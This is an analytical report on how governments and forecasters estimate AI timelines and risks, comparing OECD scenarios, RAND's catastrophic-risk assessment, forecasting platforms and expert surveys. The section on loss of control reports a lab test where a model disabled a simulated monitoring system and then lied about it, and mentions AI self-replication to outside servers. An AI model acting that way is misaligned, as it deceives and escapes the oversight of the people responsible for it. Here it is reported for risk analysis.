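One measure of software skill can't show which scenario is under way, and a system that manages longer programming tasks may still be unreliable at other work. But the measurement was a reason to think a stall at the 2025 level less likely. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and, like GO-Science, gave officials no probability to revise.

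The fastest path depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling speeds up by 10%, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would come about in 2027 if the figure were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 with no speed-up. These dates for very advanced AI appear in an annex, and the rest of the paper avoids predictions.

The definition of a month also affects the dates. Hobbs and colleagues end their projections at 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month including nights and weekends, not a working month. If task length doubles every seven months, AI would reach a working month about 15 months before a calendar month. Bengio and colleagues write that the current trend leads to software tasks of "multiple days" by 2030, but their version of the "continues" scenario includes tasks of a month. The "multiple days" figure is for tasks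 AI completes 80% of the time. The OECD's projections for the scenarios use a 50% success rate, which allows tasks five to ten times as long.

### Nine experts without numbers

The OECD paper contains no crowd forecast, and its more than 150 references include no forecasting platform, forecasting panel or survey of when experts expect AGI. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their scenarios because they considered the future of AI too uncertain. GO-Science also assigned no probabilities to its own scenarios.

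The OECD scenarios drew on interviews with nine technical experts. Seven of them also worked on the 2026 safety report, Bengio as its chair and six as senior advisers. An OECD group of experts on AI futures reviewed the scenarios, which brought in other views. Even so, Bengio and colleagues partly drew on their own team's opinions when they used the scenarios, so agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that either is right.

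Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine experts when, if ever, they expected AI with little or no human input to exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities. The AI Impacts surveys ask a similar question. The annex describes the answers in general terms, without dates or counts. Some thought AI far beyond human ability was plausible by 2030, and others doubted that it would match people even within decades.

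When Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine experts what level of performance they expected in 2030, the answers fell within the two middle scenarios, "slows" and "continues", although all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Bengio and colleagues omit this from their account of the scenarios and write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. Nine people are too few to settle that question, but a minister would probably want to know that the two extreme scenarios were included because they are possible, and that the experts behind them mostly expected something in between.

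### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be as severe as human extinction. Their section on loss of control gives no probability, either their own or one from a panel or survey. The 2023 AI Impacts survey could have shown how common the more worried view is, though its question about extinction also covered causes other than loss of control.

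According to the section, a loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the first two in laboratory tests. In one test, a model told to reach its goal at all costs disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the skills for a real loss of control, partly because the systems could not work reliably on their own for long periods. The evidence they reviewed predates December 2025, so it does not include the OpenAI security incident of July 2026.

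Disagreements about each condition multiply into a larger disagreement about the whole. Suppose one reader gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 10%. The first would put the chance of loss of control at 12.5% and the second at 0.1%, a 125-fold difference, though both could accept every sentence of the section. If a panel had estimated each condition separately, readers could see which one caused most of the disagreement.

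### RAND's assessment for Homeland Security

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre that RAND runs for the department to do the analysis. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) presents the results, which do not necessarily reflect official policy.

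Their summary compares six hazards. The table below leaves out pandemics, for which the summary gives no figure. The right-hand column converts the figures to the 30-year period in the Act, assuming the same risk every year.

| Hazard | Likelihood according to Willis and colleagues | Implied chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that could devastate a city | About once in 100 years | 26% |
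| Asteroid that could devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid that could devastate the world | About once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Not comparable, since the summary gives no period |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | From near zero to almost 40% |
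| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | None |

Geologists can count past eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Willis and colleagues wrote that there is little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk and little rigorous modelling, and that the likelihood depends on human decisions about the safety and use of AI. Their chapter on methods has a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Robert Lempert, a co-author, is known for methods of planning under the kind of deep uncertainty that GO-Science described.

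This reasoning doesn't fit the treatment of nuclear war so well. The likelihood of nuclear war also depends on human decisions, as Willis and colleagues point out, and experts disagree about it enormously. Willis and colleagues still printed the range of published estimates. They could have done the same for AI, for which estimates such as Dario Amodei's were also available. A range from negligible to over 80% isn't much more useful for planning than "deeply uncertain", but readers at least learn that estimates exist and can ask who made them and how.

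A better reason for giving AI no separate probability is that its risks overlap with others. In the summary, Willis and colleagues expect AI to amplify other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If an AI system helped someone engineer a deadly virus, the result would count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice. A forecasting question could avoid this by asking how much AI raises the chance of a pandemic. Metaculus users and superforecasters can answer such questions, but the answers are difficult to score because only one of the two worlds, with AI or without it, ever happens.

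The lack of a likelihood estimate may also have affected what Willis and colleagues proposed. For the aftermath of a nuclear war, they list stockpiles of food and medical supplies and plans to keep government running. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because it is unclear what an AI catastrophe would look like or how it would happen. But they also warn that AI could destabilise critical infrastructure, and food stocks would help in a long power failure whatever its cause. The assessment offers no support for funding such preparations because of AI.

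Willis and colleagues grouped AI with the hazards whose risk appears to be increasing over the next decade, but wrote that the uncertainty is too large to determine the size of the change with any confidence. This limited forecast is still useful to a department that has to decide which risks to review more often.

### Leaving the number to the reader

Bengio and colleagues write that governments wanted the report so that institutions facing AI risks could "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". For loss of control, the report describes the possible severity but leaves the likelihood open. As with GO-Science's scenarios, officials who set budgets must assume a likelihood themselves. Whether this is better than printing a number depends on why the number was left out.

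Disagreement among experts is the weakest reason, because a document can show disagreement in numbers, as Bengio and colleagues did by printing the 20% and the 8% side by side. Politicians might quote only the figure that suits them, as members of Congress have done with dates, but they can choose among experts just as easily when there are no numbers. Choosing whom to ask is a harder problem. A panel of AI company staff would probably give different answers from a panel of economists, and the governments that nominate advisers might argue over who sits on the panel. Publishing each group's results separately would reduce this problem but not remove it.

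Hobbs and colleagues have partly answered a serious objection to forecasting AGI, which is that the outcome is undefined. They describe one version of AGI as a system that scores 5 on every one of a set of OECD indicators. These rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 means roughly human level. The OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on all nine. A panel could forecast whether the OECD will publish ratings of 5 on all nine by the end of 2030. The indicators are still a trial version, and forecasters would have to guess how strict the raters will be, but this target is much closer to most people's idea of AGI than a test that includes assembling a model car.

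The most convincing reason to leave out an estimate for AI is the lack of a base rate. In a table beside the frequency of asteroid impacts, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would seem to have similar evidence behind it. However, Willis and colleagues already had a column for the quality of the evidence behind each assessment, so they could have printed a range of estimates for AI next to their warning that little evidence exists.

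The danger also depends on what governments do, so forecasters who give a single estimate must assume some policy. They can address this by answering conditional questions, as they did when they assumed that AI systems were better than human researchers. A panel could estimate the chance of losing control of AI if governments add no new rules, and again if they require outside testing of powerful models. The difference between the two estimates would help a government decide on such a rule more than either estimate alone, though it would depend partly on panel members' views of how well regulation works.

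Forecasts of human extinction would remain hard to score, but panels could also forecast smaller events that would be early signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues list the ability of AI systems to copy themselves and keep running among the skills that loss of control would require. They report that models in 2025 could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. A panel could forecast whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers without permission and run there for a week before anyone shuts it down. If such cases occurred, investigators could count them, and later assessments could start to estimate a base rate.

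## Forecasts commissioned or run by governments

Some governments collect their own crowd forecasts instead of citing a public website. Officials can then choose the question, which avoids a mismatch like the one in GO-Science's 2023 paper. But they can also keep the answers private, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone uses the forecasts.

### The American intelligence tournaments

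The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingency Estimation (ACE) from 2011 to 2015. IARPA set questions about world events, and rival research teams recruited volunteers to answer them. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) reports that the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, won the tournament. The term "superforecaster" comes from this project.

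According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, IARPA ran its tournaments to find out how accurate crowds are on geopolitical questions. IARPA therefore posed many questions in quick succession and scored the answers. The main audience was researchers comparing forecasting methods, rather than officials with a decision to make.

ACE did not lead to lasting use of crowd forecasting in the intelligence agencies. A press article about the UK's platform, reposted online as *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, reported that American tournaments had struggled to gain funding and acceptance, and that none was then active in the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists later urged an incoming administration to resume the work and suggested RAND as one of the organisations that could run a pilot.

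### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

RAND's platform began in 2020 as Foretell, a pilot project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students in relevant fields. CSET's researchers set the questions and published the results for policymakers.

Page and colleagues tried to use forecasts to judge how likely different scenarios were, an approach GO-Science later declined to take. They wrote three scenarios for 2025 that differed in US–China tensions and in how well the American AI industry did. They listed trends that would precede each scenario, found statistics that measured those trends and asked the crowd to forecast the statistics.

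Page and colleagues tested whether the crowd expected something unusual by comparing its forecast with a projection from past data. They divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that a change in a normally steady series counted for more. For example, the crowd forecast US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. The average departure across this and three other measures of tension was 0.6.

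Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. However, the largest departure in their results, 5.2 for remote software jobs, favoured the third scenario, in which tensions ease and the AI industry thrives. That scenario would have ranked first if they had added up the departures for and against each one. They declined to calculate totals because they had too few measures and the choice of weights would have mattered too much. That was sensible, but it means their ranking depended on their own judgement as well as on the crowd's forecasts.

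Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER in January 2022. According to CSET, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran it with Cultivate Labs, the company that built the platform. INFER said it supported the intelligence community, the Department of Defense and the Department of State, among other organisations. RAND took over in February 2024 and renamed the platform the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024).

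Under RAND, researchers and the policymakers they supported proposed topics, and platform staff broke each one into questions that could be settled, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The forecasters were members of the public, RAND staff and a group of 50 people with strong forecasting records, whom RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* describes as paid. Anyone could read the crowd's forecasts on the website, but the site did not usually identify the government client behind a question.

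The platform has since closed, and by August 2026 its website, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was a read-only archive with no explanation of the closure. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts. RAND published 409 questions over the platform's life, including those it inherited, and scored 298 of them.

### A question about Chinese AI models

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024), forecasters on the platform estimated the chance that a Chinese organisation's model would enter the overall top three on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers side by side. An organisation counted as Chinese if it was headquartered in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned or controlled by Chinese interests.

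The question opened on 7 October 2024. Each forecast covered the next twelve months, so one entered on 31 October ran until 31 October 2025. A screen from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd's estimate fell from 28% on 31 October to 24% around 22 November. Because the window moved forward with the forecasts, the fall was not simply due to an approaching deadline.

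On 23 January 2025 DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third, which settled the question. The crowd's last estimate was 30%, and 88 people had made 231 forecasts.

This result alone doesn't show that the crowd was poor at forecasting, but the event came early. If the chance had been spread evenly over the year, a 30% forecast would imply only about a 10% chance of it happening in the first three and a half months. An official who put off planning for strong Chinese competition because of the 24% forecast in November would have had about two months before the event.

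No official document is known to cite this forecast, though one may. RAND may also have delivered it privately. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists "China's AI technology" among the subjects on which the initiative collected predictions for a US government stakeholder. RAND did not name the stakeholder or the questions, so it is unclear whether the leaderboard question was one of them.

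### Chip-making machines

RAND was more open about a project on lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on chips. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, wanted to know how US export controls would affect China's efforts to make its own lithography machines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative published two questions she helped write. One was whether a Chinese organisation would produce a type of deep-ultraviolet machine suitable for high-volume manufacturing before 2026, and the other was about more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030. Dang planned to compare the crowd with RAND's analysts and use the results to inform proposed policy.

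Another page of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that in early November 2024 the crowd put the chance of the first event at 25%. RAND stopped taking forecasts at the end of that month and did not score them, because its stakeholders were interested in a longer period. Forecasters therefore had less reason to be careful than on an ordinary question.

The project led to RAND's report *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which compares the crowd with an expert panel. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the report came out in May 2026 and the experts were slightly more accurate. By then only the 2026 deadline had passed, so there was little evidence for comparing accuracy. The report is about forecasting methods, and it isn't clear whether the forecasts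 also reached officials as policy advice.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform closed before other questions reached their deadlines. One of them, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), concerned models trained with at least 10<sup>27</sup> computational operations before June 2027. In December 2025, the crowd gave a probability of 81% for an American organisation and 55% for one elsewhere. The forecasters will not be scored on this question unless a model qualified before the platform closed.

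### Cosmic Bazaar

The UK's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, is internal to government, so officials make the forecasts and are also much of the audience. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose probability yardstick GO-Science reprinted in its 2023 paper, runs it to make intelligence analysis more rigorous. INFER (2023) reported in February 2023 that the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries.

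INFER announced a joint project with Cosmic Bazaar that month. The two platforms would post identical questions on subjects including AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and their staff would compare the results. If officials and the public disagreed, analysts could check whether the officials knew something the public didn't or whether one group had overlooked a possibility.

GO-Science began consulting experts on frontier AI only two months later. Its paper cited Metaculus but did not mention Cosmic Bazaar, where part of the same government had just arranged to forecast AI questions. Perhaps none of those questions concerned AGI, or GO-Science preferred a source it could publish.

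In an August 2024 notice, the British Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers to discuss an off-the-shelf platform for combining numerical probability forecasts on "high priority questions". The notice does not say whether this platform would replace Cosmic Bazaar. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, part of the Cabinet Office, also lists crowd forecasting among the projects its assessment staff lead across government.

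### Advice that leaves no citation

The Forecasting Research Institute, which supplied most of the panel forecasts in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, says it has also advised senior American national security officials and informed research at important US and UK agencies. It has presented to or is in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, among others. The institute says it can't share most of the details.

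Some of these claims are stronger evidence of influence than others. A presentation to the Congressional Budget Office shows that staff heard the forecasts, but the staff may have ignored them. Advising an official before a decision is closer to influence, but without the details outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed the decision.

Counting published citations therefore gives only a minimum for how often governments consult crowd forecasts. It also favours public websites, because officials can link to a Metaculus forecast in a footnote but may be unable to mention a Cosmic Bazaar forecast outside government. A higher citation count for Metaculus would not be evidence that it matters more to British officials than Cosmic Bazaar, their own platform.

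Citations may understate Metaculus's influence too. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that forecasts from typical platforms are hard to cite in government reports because they don't come from the experts policymakers usually rely on. An official could be persuaded by a Metaculus median but cite only an expert survey with a similar result. The institute has an interest in this argument because it sells research based on named groups of experts, but the explanation is plausible.

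Counting citations can also overstate the influence of crowd forecasts. GO-Science's 2023 paper cites Metaculus in a footnote, and none of the paper's advice appears to depend on it, but a citation count would treat that footnote the same as a forecast that decided a budget.

### A workshop for American policymakers

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute produced forecasts for American policymakers without a government commission. At a two-day workshop, about 20 AI experts, policy specialists and experienced Metaculus forecasters studied which policies might reduce the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals.

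The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI would advance, how many developers would lead and whether companies and countries would cooperate. Participants listed developments that could lead to each scenario and ranked them. They then identified government policies and agreements between companies that could affect the twenty or so most important developments. Small teams, each with at least one experienced forecaster, then estimated probabilities.

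In a forecast about policies on AI hardware, Metaculus reported a 51% versus a 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030, presumably with and without the policies respectively. An organisation counted if it had trained a model with at least about a tenth of the computing power used for the first "transformative" AI. An aide could summarise this in a briefing as hardware rules cutting the chance of a crowded race by 17 percentage points.

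On average, only five or six people forecast each question, and Metaculus reported their median. If five participants had estimated the chance with the policies at 35%, 45%, 51%, 68% and 75%, the median would have been 51%. Replacing the participant who said 51% with one who said 70% would have raised the median to 68%, and the effect would have disappeared.

Metaculus warned that the forecasts were not fully authoritative and had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further evidence or discussion could change them considerably. Comparisons between policies are probably somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, provided the same people estimated both, because a generally pessimistic forecaster would raise both numbers and leave the difference between them similar. That difference still depends on the small group's views about how well hardware rules would work.

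Participants were not a neutral sample either. The Future of Life Institute, whose policy team helped run the workshop, had organised an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. That doesn't make the estimates wrong, but a congressional aide would have needed to know about this connection.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the results of another workshop for policy readers. Six professional forecasters and five experts estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The report advised officials to prepare for both a government-led and a private project, which would make sense at either end of that interval.

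### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

The organisations that run these programmes offer only general evidence that officials acted on the forecasts. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) called the platform's forecasts a unique source of information for US government stakeholders. RAND wrote a year later that clients were using forecasts in a broader effort to understand unlikely but severe events. Neither named a decision that a forecast had changed.

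The best-documented case involves a charitable funder, and nothing comparable is public for a government. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk in which participants predicted that most existing AI tests would soon be too easy. The institute also found that progress on those tests would not settle the main disagreements about AI's effects. It says these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better tests. The public invitation cites the tournament, which confirms part of the institute's account.

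Critics of funding for forecasting want to know what changed because of the forecasts and whether the change did any good. They argue that it isn't enough to say forecasts "informed" a policy. Some also think the field's association with online betting damages its reputation with officials.

The institute largely accepts the demand for better evidence. It says confidentiality stops it from publishing its strongest examples, so it shows them to its funders, who judge their value. Funders can see more than the public, but they can't easily know what an agency would have done otherwise, and they may be inclined to believe that their grants worked.

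It also replies that forecasting should be compared with research groups such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, because the benefits of both are spread among many users. The comparison suits the institute's published panels well but its confidential advice less, because outsiders cannot reuse or correct that advice.

The institute also argues that governments and charities will spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a small fraction of that on better estimates is worthwhile if it changes people's views. That is true only if the estimates make those views more accurate. The institute finds that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI tests, and an agency that trusted such a forecast might have prepared too late.

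Serious efforts to serve decision-makers are only a few years old, and any influence they have will be hard to trace. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* treats forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods. An analyst who works this way might move a judgement from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility" after seeing a crowd's forecast, without mentioning the crowd in the final assessment.

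Agencies could test whether crowd forecasts influence decisions without publishing anything secret. Before reading a forecast, an official could write down the planned decision and the probability behind it, then record afterward whether either changed. After fifty such decisions, the agency would know how often forecasts changed officials' plans or estimates and, once the events were settled, whether the officials or the crowd had been more accurate.

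## How the cited numbers changed, and how crowds and experts have scored

In October 2023, GO-Science wrote that forecasts on "prediction platforms" put AGI much earlier than expert surveys did. It cited the Metaculus question on weakly general AI but did not give the median forecast. News reports, blog posts and archived Metaculus pages can be used to estimate what officials saw that month and to follow both AGI questions since then. Many shorter-term questions about AI have also been resolved, so there is now some record of how accurate different groups of forecasters have been.

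### The Metaculus medians from 2020 to 2026

Stored copies of Metaculus pages are hard to date because an archive can hold an old version of a page under a recent date. The numbers of forecasters and comments on the page are a better guide than the storage date, since both normally rise over time. For example, a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* that lists 1,516 forecasters is almost certainly older than the December 2024 copy, which lists 1,554.

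The earlier figures come from records made at the time. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives both medians for 31 October 2022, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gave rough ones on 24 March 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* has the median for weakly general AI from that summer. A repost by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) dates the article to 18 July.

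| When | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away | Leong |
| 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| Undated, before December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
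| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| Around the turn of 2024–25 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| By late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

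The weakly general median in October 2023 was most likely in 2026. The closest dated reading, from three months earlier, is January 2026, but the undated copies show that the median moved to late 2027 sometime before December 2024, so it could already have been in 2027. The general median was probably in the early 2030s. It was about 2033 in March 2023, and it was 29 November 2031 and 1 January 2032 in the oldest undated copies, which had 1,421 and 1,437 forecasters.

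GO-Science's "much sooner" was probably true of both questions. Even the harder one had a median several years before 2040, the early end of the range GO-Science gave for expert surveys.

The paper's footnote now leads to a median in 2027, but the original figure would mislead readers too. If it was still close to January 2026, that date has passed and the question is still open. Passing one median date doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since they gave an even chance that the milestone would come later. But in the 39 months from July 2023 to late October 2026, the expected arrival came only about 20 months closer.

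Crowd dates for AGI have moved later as well as earlier. They moved much earlier from 2020 to 2023. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved fourteen months later, so the milestone looked further away than it had the previous summer. By late October 2026 that median had moved earlier by almost ten months, and the median for general AI by more than two years.

These changes affect two comparisons in earlier sections. Roman Yampolskiy told the UK's human rights committee in December 2025 that prediction markets pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. The weakly general median was then close to his early date, but the general median was about 2032, so his later date probably came from another source. When GO-Science published its scenarios in June 2026, the general median was February 2033. The scenario in which current trends continue has AI matching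 most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, about three years earlier than the crowd's median at the time. The two did not match until a few months later.

### What specialists say now

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its survey of machine learning researchers ran in October 2023, the same month that GO-Science published its paper. GO-Science could not have used the results, which moved the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than a decade earlier. The next edition came out in September 2026. Researchers answered it in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, so the data were more than 18 months old on publication.

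The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent estimates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they dated | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
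| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2059, or 2060 in a later analysis |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
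| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition leaves out physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which HLMI includes, and allows machines to cost more than people. The panel's AGI should therefore arrive before HLMI, but its experts gave a date eight years later than the one AI Impacts respondents had given for HLMI sixteen months earlier.

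Some of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agrees, since agreement can lag behind the technology. The groups also differ. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

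The panel's 2050 date for AGI applies only if most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. An expert who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so that expert would consider AGI by then less likely than not.

The gap between the researchers' HLMI date and the Metaculus median for the general question has narrowed when the two are compared at the same time. The Metaculus median was about twenty years earlier in 2022, roughly fifteen years earlier in October 2023 and about twelve years earlier in December 2024. Most of the narrowing came from the researchers, whose date moved from 2059 to 2042, while the general median has stayed between 2030 and 2033 since the spring of 2023.

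### How wording changes the answers

The largest known effect of wording is in the AI Impacts surveys. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the December 2024 answers, the date for occupations was 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains for the previous round, which had a similar gap (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations). According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey aren't sure why the gap is so large.

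Headlines normally use only the earlier date. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving out the occupation answers was a source of bias in its 2059 figure. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the dates also depend on analysts' judgements. Each respondent gives only three combinations of year and probability, so analysts have to choose what curve to fit through them and how to merge different respondents' curves.

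The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described below, also contradicted themselves. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which the experts gave a 16% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave a 10% chance of such growth by 2100. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so the label "transformative AI" apparently led people to give a higher number. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed with a statement that AGI would arise by the end of 2072.

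A difference of five or ten years between two sources is too small to interpret unless people answered the same question in both. Someone preparing a briefing can check this by copying each question's wording next to its date.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included AI specialists, generalists in existential risk, and specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revised their forecasts after debate and could win prizes for persuasive written reasons. Forecasts about the distant future can't yet be scored against outcomes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages careful thinking but doesn't penalise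 mistakes that the whole group shares.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. One question asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar places it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, because it includes most of the general question's tests but not the model car test. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the same day, the Metaculus forecast for the harder general question was 2040, so the superforecasters expected such a system at least twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd did.

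Debate reduced the spread of the superforecasters' estimates on this question by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%. An official who saw only the first figure might have taken the superforecasters' closer agreement as a sign that their estimates were reliable.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's near-term questions. Four were about AI, three on the best test scores by June 2025 and one on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

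| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Ethan Mollick quoted the Olympiad forecasts to the UK committee. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, which met the gold standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Mollick's example was typical of the tournament's AI questions, in that both groups expected slower progress than occurred and the superforecasters were further off on all four.

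Four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four for the same reason, so the misses in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The institute's newer panel has repeated part of the error. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026. Todd is a member of the panel and has argued that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. He chose which questions to show, but also reported his own misses.

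On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panel members expected. The best systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the problems in June 2026, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the forecasts were already too low before the correction. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The top score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

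These questions can already count as misses, though some have December 2026 deadlines, because a record score can't fall. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Panel members did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

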